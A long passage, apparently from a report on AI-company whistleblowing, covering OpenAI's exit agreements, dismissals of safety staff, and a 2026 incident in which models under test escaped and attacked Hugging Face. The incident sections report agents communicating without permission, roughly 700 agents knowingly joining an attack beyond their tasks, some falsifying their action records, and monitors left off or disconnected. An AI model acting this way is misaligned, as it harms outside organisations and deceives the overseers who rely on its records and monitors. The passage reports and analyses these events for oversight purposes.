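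Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with that prediction. She said colleagues had brought her into launch discussions, knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that staff can tolerate internal objections, but leaves open how they would feel about one published in a newspaper.

The letter limited the fourth commitment by requiring employees to use an adequate anonymous process first and to avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily. But the signatories wrote that this process had to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and that employees should remain free to go public until it existed. A company without one would have had to tolerate publication straight away. This gave companies a reason to build the process quickly, which was part of the purpose, but it also meant that Achiam's worry had some basis. Mowshowitz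 supported the first three commitments and thought the fourth went too far. He distinguished between dismissing people who reveal secrets, taking their equity and suing them, and thought it highly reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue.

### The complaint to the SEC

In a letter dated July 1, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC's chairman about the agreements. The *Washington Post* obtained the letter from a source in Congress. According to a press release from the whistleblowers' lawyers, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), OpenAI's contracts broke Rule 21F-17 in four ways. The rule bars companies from impeding reports to the SEC. The table lists the allegations and the likely effect of each on an employee.

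| Term alleged | How it could impede a report |
|---|---|
| A ban on disparagement with no exception for the SEC | Reporting a securities violation could itself break the contract |
| The company's consent needed before giving confidential information to federal authorities | The employee would have to reveal the report to the company first |
| A duty to keep the agreement itself secret | The SEC might never learn that the other terms existed |
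| A waiver of whistleblower awards | The employee would lose the financial reason to report |

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and present employees about their right to report. They wanted enforcement even though OpenAI had begun to change its terms. There is a good argument for that, because if a company can quietly drop an unlawful term once a journalist finds it, it has little reason not to try the term.

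OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, and that it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The SEC has not announced any finding or penalty over the agreements. It usually says nothing when it closes an inquiry without taking action, so its silence does not show whether it investigated.

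In a letter dated July 22, 2024, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues asked whether OpenAI would give up every term that could penalise employees who spoke publicly, including its power to keep them out of tender offers. They also noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and policies against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself.

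Kwon replied on July 31. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except where the promise was mutual. Kwon also described the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline OpenAI had opened in March. On tender offers, he repeated that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so. That was true as far as anyone knows, but the senators had asked about selling equity, and a quick reader could have thought his answer covered that too.

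The next day Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked how many times since the start of 2023 employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had agreed. The question addressed the consent term, because any such requests would show that employees believed they needed permission. Grassley's staff had already asked OpenAI twice for its agreements but had not received them.

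A week later Warren and Trahan (2024), a senator and a representative from Massachusetts, asked OpenAI how many reports its Integrity Line hotline had received and how many had reached the board. OpenAI is not known to have published those figures. The employee handbook now permitted reports to government agencies, and the two legislators also asked whether the handbook or a signed agreement would prevail if they conflicted. Employees needed that answer before they could rely on the handbook.

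### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

A board can act only on the information it receives. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within days, and most of the directors left. One former director later accused him of withholding information. Leopold Aschenbrenner was a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He says he tried to give directors information himself and suffered for it.

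Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo about OpenAI's security, as Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported. He considered the security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key technical secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to board members. He said human resources then formally warned him for doing so.

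OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He said the official reason was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028, which he said was already public. He said OpenAI also told him that it would have given him a warning instead of firing him if not for the security memo. He left shortly before equity worth close to $1 million was due to vest. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers, and he refused.

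OpenAI disputes this. Its spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, said the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Fortune (2024) cites an earlier report that the alleged leak was to journalists, which differs from Aschenbrenner's version. Neither side has published the records that could show who is right.

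A hacker breached OpenAI in 2023, and the company told its employees that April but not the public or the FBI. CryptoSlate reported that, according to Bourgeois, OpenAI had dealt with the incident and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined. If so, the directors already knew about the breach, and they learned from the memo that an employee thought the defences were still weak. Managers are less likely to pass on a judgement like that than news of an incident, especially if they disagree with it.

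The law would probably not have helped Aschenbrenner even if his account is entirely true. The remark about the memo would be strong evidence under the contributing-factor standard, since it would mean that he was dismissed rather than warned because of his report. But he would first have needed a statute that protected the memo. OpenAI was an unlisted company, so section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley did not directly cover it, and it did not have to give staff a confidential route to independent directors. Weak security also does not necessarily break any law.

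### What changed, and what outsiders could not know

By the autumn of 2024, OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard paperwork, promised not to cancel vested equity and published its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024). It had also withdrawn a term that put employees' vested equity at risk if the company dismissed them for cause, which could include a breach of confidentiality. That term had been in the agreements employees signed on joining. OpenAI kept its ordinary confidentiality agreements and its control over tender offers.

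OpenAI's release emails were inconsistent. Some said only that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than ending it. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, received an email that let him criticise OpenAI but apparently not mention that he had been bound by an agreement, so he wrote back to ask permission. Piper was still confident that the release was broad. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email, apart from people with mutual agreements. Those people included Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI.

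The agreements also affected people who check AI companies. *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and an early version counted six former employees then working on safety evaluations and twelve on AI policy. Several of them later said they had never signed, but Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had. She said OpenAI had recently released her by email, although the agreement required both parties to sign any change. Until she disclosed this, readers of METR's work could not have known that its founder had promised not to disparage a company whose models METR tested.

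Barnes said that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, and she had sold her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest. In her experience, confidentiality agreements, companies' informal power over researchers and a wish to stay neutral did more to discourage criticism. Her account suggests that removing the non-disparagement terms solved only part of the problem. If an engineer learns at work that a model is unmonitored, a confidentiality agreement covers that fact even if the engineer is free to criticise the company.

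The secrecy of the terms did a separate kind of harm, because it led outsiders to misread silence. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a company does or does not have a serious hidden safety problem. Let *x* be the chance that some former employee criticises its safety publicly if there is a problem, and *y* the chance that someone does so anyway if there is none. If nobody speaks, the chance that there is a problem becomes

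(1 − *x*) ÷ ((1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*))

With *x* at 80% and *y* at 10%, silence lowers the estimated chance of a problem from 50% to 18%. If secret agreements cut *x* to 8% and *y* to 1%, silence lowers it only to 48%. An outsider who knows about the agreements therefore learns almost nothing from silence, while one who does not still arrives at 18% and is badly misled, although nobody has said anything false. The percentages are illustrative, but the error occurs whenever agreements suppress criticism and outsiders do not know it.

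*Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI* proposed that former employees who were free to speak should say so publicly, which would make the silence of the rest more noticeable. Only five had reported being released when the list first appeared, and Piper thought most people saw no reason to make an announcement. Barnes liked another idea, from Paul Christiano, also a former OpenAI researcher. A company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a given level of capability until it had a particular safeguard, and employees could anonymously add corrections that readers would see beside those statements. If a marked statement had no corrections, that would be some evidence that it was true, provided employees believed the company could not find out who had written a correction.

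## Warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach of 2026

OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024 discouraged former employees from criticising the company. Two years later, two current employees told its top executives about a gap in its safeguards, and the executives carried on as before. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The case resembles the hypothetical about the engineer who knows that a model ran without a monitor, except that these employees reported what they knew.

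### The emails and the executives' reply

The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) that two employees wrote months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the text of the article carried by Business Standard, the employees also said that OpenAI introduced no further security measures.

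OpenAI's own account supports the employees' main point. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) says that the company already had automated monitors that read its models' chains of thought. They covered many of its largest training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. This estimate may overstate what the monitors available when the employees wrote could have done, because OpenAI had since improved its techniques with the benefit of hindsight.

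Monitoring would also have helped only if someone had acted on the alerts. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet without permission, and that testing continued despite an alert in June. Security staff opened an incident on July 5 and fixed some of the weaknesses, but the leaders handling it did not understand the significance of what the team had seen in May, and testing resumed. At Cruise, too, people in one part of the company had information that people in another part needed.

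OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has dedicated internal channels for them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. He also said that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster. But having internal channels does not address the complaint, because the two employees had already reached the people in charge.

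The executives had some reason to press on. Tests show what a model can do, and a company that postpones them knows less about its own model. Managers also hear many warnings that come to nothing, while newspapers report the ones that came true. Still, acting on a warning can make sense even when it is probably wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring would cost $1 million in computing and delay, and would prevent a breach that would cost $100 million. It is worth adding if the chance of a breach without it is above 1%. OpenAI had hoped to save time, but after the breach it paused some training, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold.

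### The question Congress asked

On August 10, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 28 colleagues sent OpenAI a letter with 23 questions (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). They asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it that such an incident could happen and, if so, what it had done in response (question 6). They also asked whether OpenAI had monitored the models, and mentioned a Reuters report that someone had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests (question 8).

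OpenAI replied on August 31, referring the members to material it had already published and to reports by outsiders. In a second letter, dated September 2, Representative Casar's office listed nine matters that the reply had left unanswered, including the disconnected monitors. The list, which was not meant to be complete, did not include earlier warnings, and Casar had no way of knowing that this was one of the more important gaps. The Times published its article on September 29. A month later, Casar and other House Democrats wrote again, pointing out that the August reply had not mentioned the two employees' warnings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

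If the people who wrote the reply knew about the emails, the reply was misleading by omission, because a reader who asks about warnings and hears of none will tend to assume there were none. But the writers may not have known. The paralegal who drafted Cruise's crash report, for example, left out the dragging because nobody had told her about it.

The law gave OpenAI little reason to investigate more thoroughly. The federal ban on false statements to Congress covers documents required by law and inquiries under a committee's authority, so it probably does not apply to a company's answer to a letter from individual members. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September that carries more legal risk because it belongs to a Senate subcommittee. He gave Altman until October 1 to answer 16 questions, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

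### Who told the public first

The public learned late about other events too. In a September 9 letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The table draws on OpenAI's August account, Casar's first letter, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and reports by Koch and the news site Common Dreams. A dash means these sources give no date.

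| Incident | When OpenAI knew | When OpenAI told the public | Who revealed it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models communicating without permission, from May | Late May | August 5, at a security conference | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face breach, July | July 20 | July 21 | Hugging Face, July 16 |
| Break-in affecting a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, July | — | By August 26 | Modal's technology chief, to Reuters, late July |
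| Unauthorised actions in tests by two outside evaluators | — | August 4 | The UK's AI Security Institute for its own tests; OpenAI for those of the company Irregular |
| Incident involving a German-language wiki | Weeks before the public | — | Outside investigators; Reuters reported it on September 4 |
| Incident involving an Australian Medicare website | — | — | The New York Times reported it on September 23 |
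| Incidents involving US government websites | — | — | The New York Times reported them on September 25 |

Koch criticises OpenAI for admitting its part in the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it. That seems unfair if OpenAI's timeline is right, because the company first connected its models to the breach on July 20 and disclosed the connection the next day. The criticism is stronger for the German wiki. When asked about the delays in revealing the later incidents, Altman said, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

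When a model interfered with another organisation, people outside OpenAI could notice and often disclosed it before the company did. The unauthorised communication that began in May took place largely inside OpenAI's own systems, and the company took about ten weeks to disclose it. The emails to executives were even harder for outsiders to discover, because neither Hugging Face nor Modal could have found them in its logs. The public depended on employees willing to talk to reporters.

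### What METR could learn in six days

OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days in late July and August. It had planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice to fill gaps the team had pointed out. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts of the models' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the models had exchanged. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee but used free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its analysis.

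METR found that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and some falsified small parts of the record of their actions. METR had so much material to read that it relied heavily on OpenAI's own models to read it, and it warned that those models made mistakes and might have misled it.

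OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, June 26 to July 13, and the two agreed on seven questions about the models and their behaviour. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated the breach or whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. METR could not use the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. In his September letter, Casar complained that "hand-picked investigators" with supervised access were no substitute for releasing the logs.

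METR does not mention the two employees' warnings in its account of the investigation's scope, interviews and limitations. The Times described the emails a month later and said that nobody had previously reported them. METR's staff may have heard about the warnings privately, but none of the seven questions gave them a reason to ask. They had also asked to meet researchers investigating the incident, not necessarily the people who had objected to the testing beforehand.

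Even so, the interviews gave METR information about events outside the permitted dates. Several researchers said that the models had tended to set up unauthorised ways of communicating since at least May, which the July transcripts alone would not have shown. METR lists the ability to interview staff among the requirements for a thorough investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

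METR's staff also said that, while drafting their report and negotiating redactions, they kept in mind that a report that went badly for OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They said this had affected some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions. Financial auditors would recognise this pressure. An employee's disclosure to METR would not remove it, but METR would find it harder to leave out an awkward fact if the employee could later say that METR had known.

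### California's lawsuit over safety claims

In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The employees' emails could be relevant to both accusations.

The state usually brings deception cases under its laws on unfair competition and false advertising, and neither requires proof that a company intended to deceive. A company can violate the false advertising law if it should have known, with reasonable care, that a statement was untrue or misleading. If OpenAI's executives had already read the emails when the company told the public that it monitored its models properly during testing, the emails would be strong evidence against it. They would be much less useful against a general statement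 that OpenAI is committed to safety, which the company could defend as an opinion or an aspiration. Pusateri's response to the Times was largely of this kind.

A public nuisance is, roughly, something that harms or endangers many people at once. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court held manufacturers liable for promoting the paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. If courts require similar knowledge here, the state could use the emails to show what OpenAI's executives had heard. OpenAI could answer that a warning about poor monitoring was not a warning that a model would attack another company. It could also argue that break-ins at a few organisations did not harm the public at large.

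Alleging deception may also help protect employees, because California's general whistleblower law covers reports of lawbreaking. Poor monitoring alone may not be illegal, but a misleading public claim about it might be, and California's law for frontier AI companies separately restricts misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who gave the attorney general both the email and the public claim would have a better case for protection than one who reported only the poor monitoring. The attorney general can also use the courts to demand internal emails, which METR and Casar could not do.

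### How the warnings could have travelled further

OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, would have made little difference if it had sent the employees' concern back to executives who wanted to release the models on time. OpenAI would have needed a rule that sent reports on certain subjects beyond those executives. For example, any report that a safeguard was missing from tests of the newest models could go automatically to the board's Safety and Security Committee, with the executives' reply attached, before those tests continued. The committee oversaw OpenAI's review after the breach, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), so such reports were within its remit.

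OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate concerns, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. For the most severe automated alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This is an improvement, but a test without a monitor produces no alert, so someone has to notice that the monitor is missing and report it. OpenAI's August account includes no similar deadline for responding to such a report.

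METR would have needed a list of unresolved staff concerns about testing, ideally on its first day, and a scope that included safeguards. Employees would also have needed permission to approach METR without going through a manager. They would have wanted that permission in writing, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn in a dispute over what they had shared with outsiders.

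OpenAI needed to make someone responsible for checking its answer to Casar's sixth question with the safety and security teams before replying to Congress. A log of earlier warnings would have made that check quick. The two employees could also have written to Casar themselves, since his letter was public. But section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley would probably not have protected them, because OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange. The Times published their account 29 days after OpenAI sent its reply.

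## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

METR's investigators needed help from OpenAI staff to examine the Hugging Face breach. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was their technical point of contact. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for what it called mishandling sensitive information. Korbak says he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. Whichever account is right, the case may make other employees more reluctant to help outside evaluators.

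### From the first reports to the letter from Congress

The *Wall Street Journal* first reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, which OpenAI did not name. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's first explanation, that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Koch points out that only two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed the White House accord, which includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

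On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They denied wrongdoing and wrote that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

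OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a research leader told staff this in an October 7 memo, the day before the letter became public, and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." On October 9, OpenAI posted on X that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called the violations a breach of trust but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

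According to reports later that month, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt in which someone had turned on disappearing messages, which deletes messages after a set time. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of the three outsiders OpenAI had let into its offices to investigate the breach.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers" (Constantin 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained 11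 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. A specific answer about what the researchers shared would do more to settle the dispute than anything either side had said publicly by then.

### What each researcher says

OpenAI has made the same general accusation against all three researchers, but they describe three quite different events. The table gives their accounts, taken from their letter and posts on X, and lists the records that could confirm or refute each one.

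| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing | His instructions as METR's contact, his messages to METR, and the policies in force on each date |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed | The documents he sent, the originals, and his managers' replies |
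| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported her mistake within minutes | Email access logs, her requests to the IT department, and her message to the executive |

Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only in conversation. In a meeting, the company's head of safety told him that OpenAI no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says OpenAI did not tell him which messages to METR were the problem, or when he had sent them.

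Balesni had helped investigate the breach, but the letter focuses on his effort to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning monitorable. Monitors can read a model's chain of thought only while the model reasons in text that people can follow, and a company that adopts a less readable design may gain an advantage over companies that don't. Any agreement therefore required long conversations with people outside OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni discussed this work with board members and senior executives and understood that they supported it.

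Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had managed an executive's email for recruiting. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as hers, with nothing to distinguish them. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access both before and after she opened a sensitive email by mistake.

OpenAI disputes the impression these accounts give. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. If "more than once" applies to each of them, OpenAI's case against Wang must include more than a single mistaken click. "Went beyond" also suggests that contact with an evaluator was part of the case against at least one of them. But Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. OpenAI may have meant a different group, Greenblatt's employer Redwood,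 or it may have been avoiding the question.

The researchers also denied leaking a story to *The Information*, an accusation that OpenAI had not made publicly. The article, published on September 1, was about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and its effect on monitoring. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they did not know who the source was and had no reason to leak the story, because it had damaged their efforts to agree limits between companies. They said they had also heard a rumour about a shared memo to the board, but that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

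### Where the accounts conflict

Neither side disputes that the researchers' work included some contact with outside evaluators, or that Wang opened an email meant for someone else. Balesni says he edited material and then sent it outside the company. The two sides disagree about whether anything confidential got out, whether the rules were clear when the three acted, and whether OpenAI has given its real reasons for the dismissals.

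OpenAI refers to "established company procedures" and "clear policies", while the researchers wrote that the investigation of the breach had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can have a clear general policy against sharing confidential information but no settled rule for an employee whose manager has asked him to help outside investigators. Dated copies of the policies would show what rules existed when Korbak sent his messages, and the instructions he received would show whether OpenAI had made an exception for him.

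Balesni's case resembles that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also said he had removed the confidential parts of a document before sharing it outside OpenAI. An independent reviewer could largely settle the question about Balesni by comparing his edited documents with the originals, without publishing either. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) had found no such review by October 11.

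Disappearing messages are harder to interpret. An employee who knows that a conversation breaks the rules has an obvious reason to delete it. But people who work on security often use the setting routinely, and either person in a two-person Signal chat can turn it on for both, so Greenblatt may have done so. The dates also matter, because messages to Greenblatt in early August, when OpenAI had invited him into its offices, could have been part of Korbak's assignment, while messages in late September would need another explanation. Deletion may also have destroyed the best evidence for either side, including messages that could have cleared the researchers.

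### The case for OpenAI

An AI company needs to keep some secrets even from well-meaning people. If Bloomberg's report is right, some of the information would have helped a competitor, and possibly an attacker trying to get into OpenAI's systems. A small nonprofit may protect its files less well than OpenAI does, so a secret can leak even if the recipient never means to share it. OpenAI had also just suffered a serious security failure, so it would be odd for the company to become more relaxed about employees reading an executive's email or discussing its infrastructure in private chats.

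Uncontrolled sharing could also harm the evaluators. OpenAI and METR had negotiated which dates METR could examine, which questions it would answer and what OpenAI could redact. If employees can ignore those terms whenever they think it would help, the company gains nothing by negotiating them, and the next company may not invite METR. Even someone who wants evaluators to have far more access might prefer them to get it by agreement.

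A manager could also reasonably object to employees discussing the breach with an outside investigator in self-deleting messages, whatever they contained. Companies that expect lawsuits or official inquiries have to preserve relevant records, and OpenAI could expect both after the breach. By early October, California's attorney general had sent it an investigative subpoena.

OpenAI has fair reasons not to publish its evidence, since the details could reveal the secrets it accuses the researchers of mishandling. Those reasons do not apply to sharing the evidence privately with the researchers, because a letter listing dates and documents would have exposed no secret they did not already know. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns, but predicted that it would not, because he thought its stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI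 also did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken and how it protects employees who raise safety concerns.

Altman had promised evaluators access under arrangements that OpenAI would agree to. That promise didn't let each employee decide what to send. Koch therefore oversimplifies the opposing argument when he writes that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for sharing it.

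### The effect on staff who talk to evaluators

The researchers' best argument is that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Wang wrote more bluntly on X that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

Uncertainty about a rule can silence more people than the rule itself. Suppose an employee knows ten facts that would help an evaluator, and thinks each one has a 3% chance of being forbidden and leading to dismissal if shared. Sharing all ten carries a 26% chance of dismissal (1 − 0.97^10), a risk few people would accept to be helpful. If OpenAI said clearly which facts were secret, and only one of the ten was on the list, the employee could safely share the other nine. The evaluator would learn nine facts instead of none, and the secret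 would be just as well protected. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows why OpenAI would also benefit from the clear rules the researchers requested.

This was especially important in Korbak's role, because evaluators ask their contact for records and introductions, and the contact can interpret each request narrowly or generously. In the hypothetical case of the engineer whose company left one model unmonitored for nine days, an evaluator might ask the company for a list of monitored models. A nervous contact would send only the list, while a confident one would add that a model is missing from it. An evaluator who received only the list would probably not notice the omission, because the list truthfully answers the question.

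Several OpenAI researchers had already helped METR in August by describing events from before the agreed review period, and this information improved METR's report. An employee who has since seen a security guard escort METR's contact out of the building might discuss only events within the agreed period.

The reported phone checks could make staff even more cautious. California law generally bars employers from demanding workers' personal messages, except those an employer reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation. An employee who wants to ask an outside expert whether something at work is dangerous therefore cannot assume that messages on a personal phone will stay private.

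So far, the evidence that staff have become more fearful comes almost entirely from the three people OpenAI dismissed. They are in touch with former colleagues and may well be right, but they have an interest in saying so. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals, which is consistent with both its policy of neutrality and its dependence on OpenAI's goodwill. The assessors now arriving at OpenAI could provide better evidence. Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so it could report how many employees it asked to interview and how many refused. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers in August, and the claim would be supported if far fewer spoke to it on a longer visit.

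### Whether the three were whistleblowers

The House Democrats called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but the term fits awkwardly with what Korbak and Balesni say, which is that they were doing their jobs with their managers' knowledge and passed on nothing confidential. If that is true, they may have been helpful to METR without reporting any wrongdoing or danger. They would have a stronger claim to the term if they did secretly warn an outsider about a danger the company was hiding, but then their public account would be wrong.

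The law offers little protection in either case. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, whom Nolan quotes, said California law protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press. He knew of no law covering reports to an AI safety organisation and thought there probably should not be one. He added that this did not make the dismissals right, and that he would reserve judgement until more facts were known.

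The researchers might do better to rely on what they said inside OpenAI. Balesni, for example, discussed monitorability with board members and executives. But a general argument for keeping models monitorable may not amount to an allegation that anyone broke a law, and a court would still need evidence that those discussions contributed to his dismissal.

### Why motive is hard to prove

All three had posted on X in September about safety or about slowing the development of the most advanced models, according to CNBC reporting cited in Bot Mutiny. The timing does not prove retaliation. Raising concerns is a large part of a safety researcher's job, so most who lose their jobs for any reason will have raised one recently.

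A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the share of dismissals that are retaliation for raising a concern, and *k* the share of staff who have raised a concern recently. Assume that people dismissed for other reasons are as likely as anyone else to have raised one. Among dismissed employees who had recently raised a concern, the share who suffered retaliation is

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *k*)

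If *p* is 20% and only 5% of staff raise concerns, as might be true in a payroll department, the answer is 83%. In a safety team where 80% of staff raise concerns, it is 24%, barely above the initial 20%. These figures are made up for illustration, but the same timing is much weaker evidence in a department where most staff raise concerns. Wang coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown. OpenAI plainly did not dismiss everyone who agreed with her, since 394 of its employees signed a petition calling for a slowdown.

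Close contact with METR was much rarer than public concern about safety, and two of the three researchers had worked on the breach investigation, which makes the pattern more suspicious. But the calculation's assumption fails here, because the people who talk most to outside investigators also have the most opportunities to break a confidentiality rule. Anyone honestly investigating leaks would also look at them first.

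OpenAI had faced a similar suspicion earlier in the year. In January it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned ChatGPT mode for adult conversations and raised concerns about its safeguards against child exploitation, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Tech Brew plainly found the timing suspicious, but objecting to risky products was presumably part of her job too, so the timing alone is weak evidence that she was dismissed for her objections.

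The discrimination allegation makes her case even harder for outsiders to judge than the researchers'. An employer has to take such an allegation seriously and has good reasons to keep the details private, but an employer that wanted to remove a troublesome executive could use it as an excuse and give the public the same explanation. Managers might also have investigated a real complaint more eagerly because they were tired of her objections.

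The contributing-factor standard covers mixed motives of this kind, since a protected report need not be the only reason for a dismissal. When the employer has to prove that it would have acted anyway, the most useful evidence is usually how it treated other people. OpenAI's explanation would look weak if the company had only warned other employees who used disappearing messages with outsiders or opened the wrong person's email, and much stronger if it had dismissed people on its sales team for the same conduct. The House Democrats asked whether OpenAI had dismissed others who raised concerns, but it would be just as informative to know who had broken the same rules and kept their jobs.

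But this standard only helps employees whom some law protects. A researcher who reported only to METR may never reach the stage where OpenAI has to produce its records, and the public may never learn the motive for the dismissal.

### What staff may tell the embedded assessors

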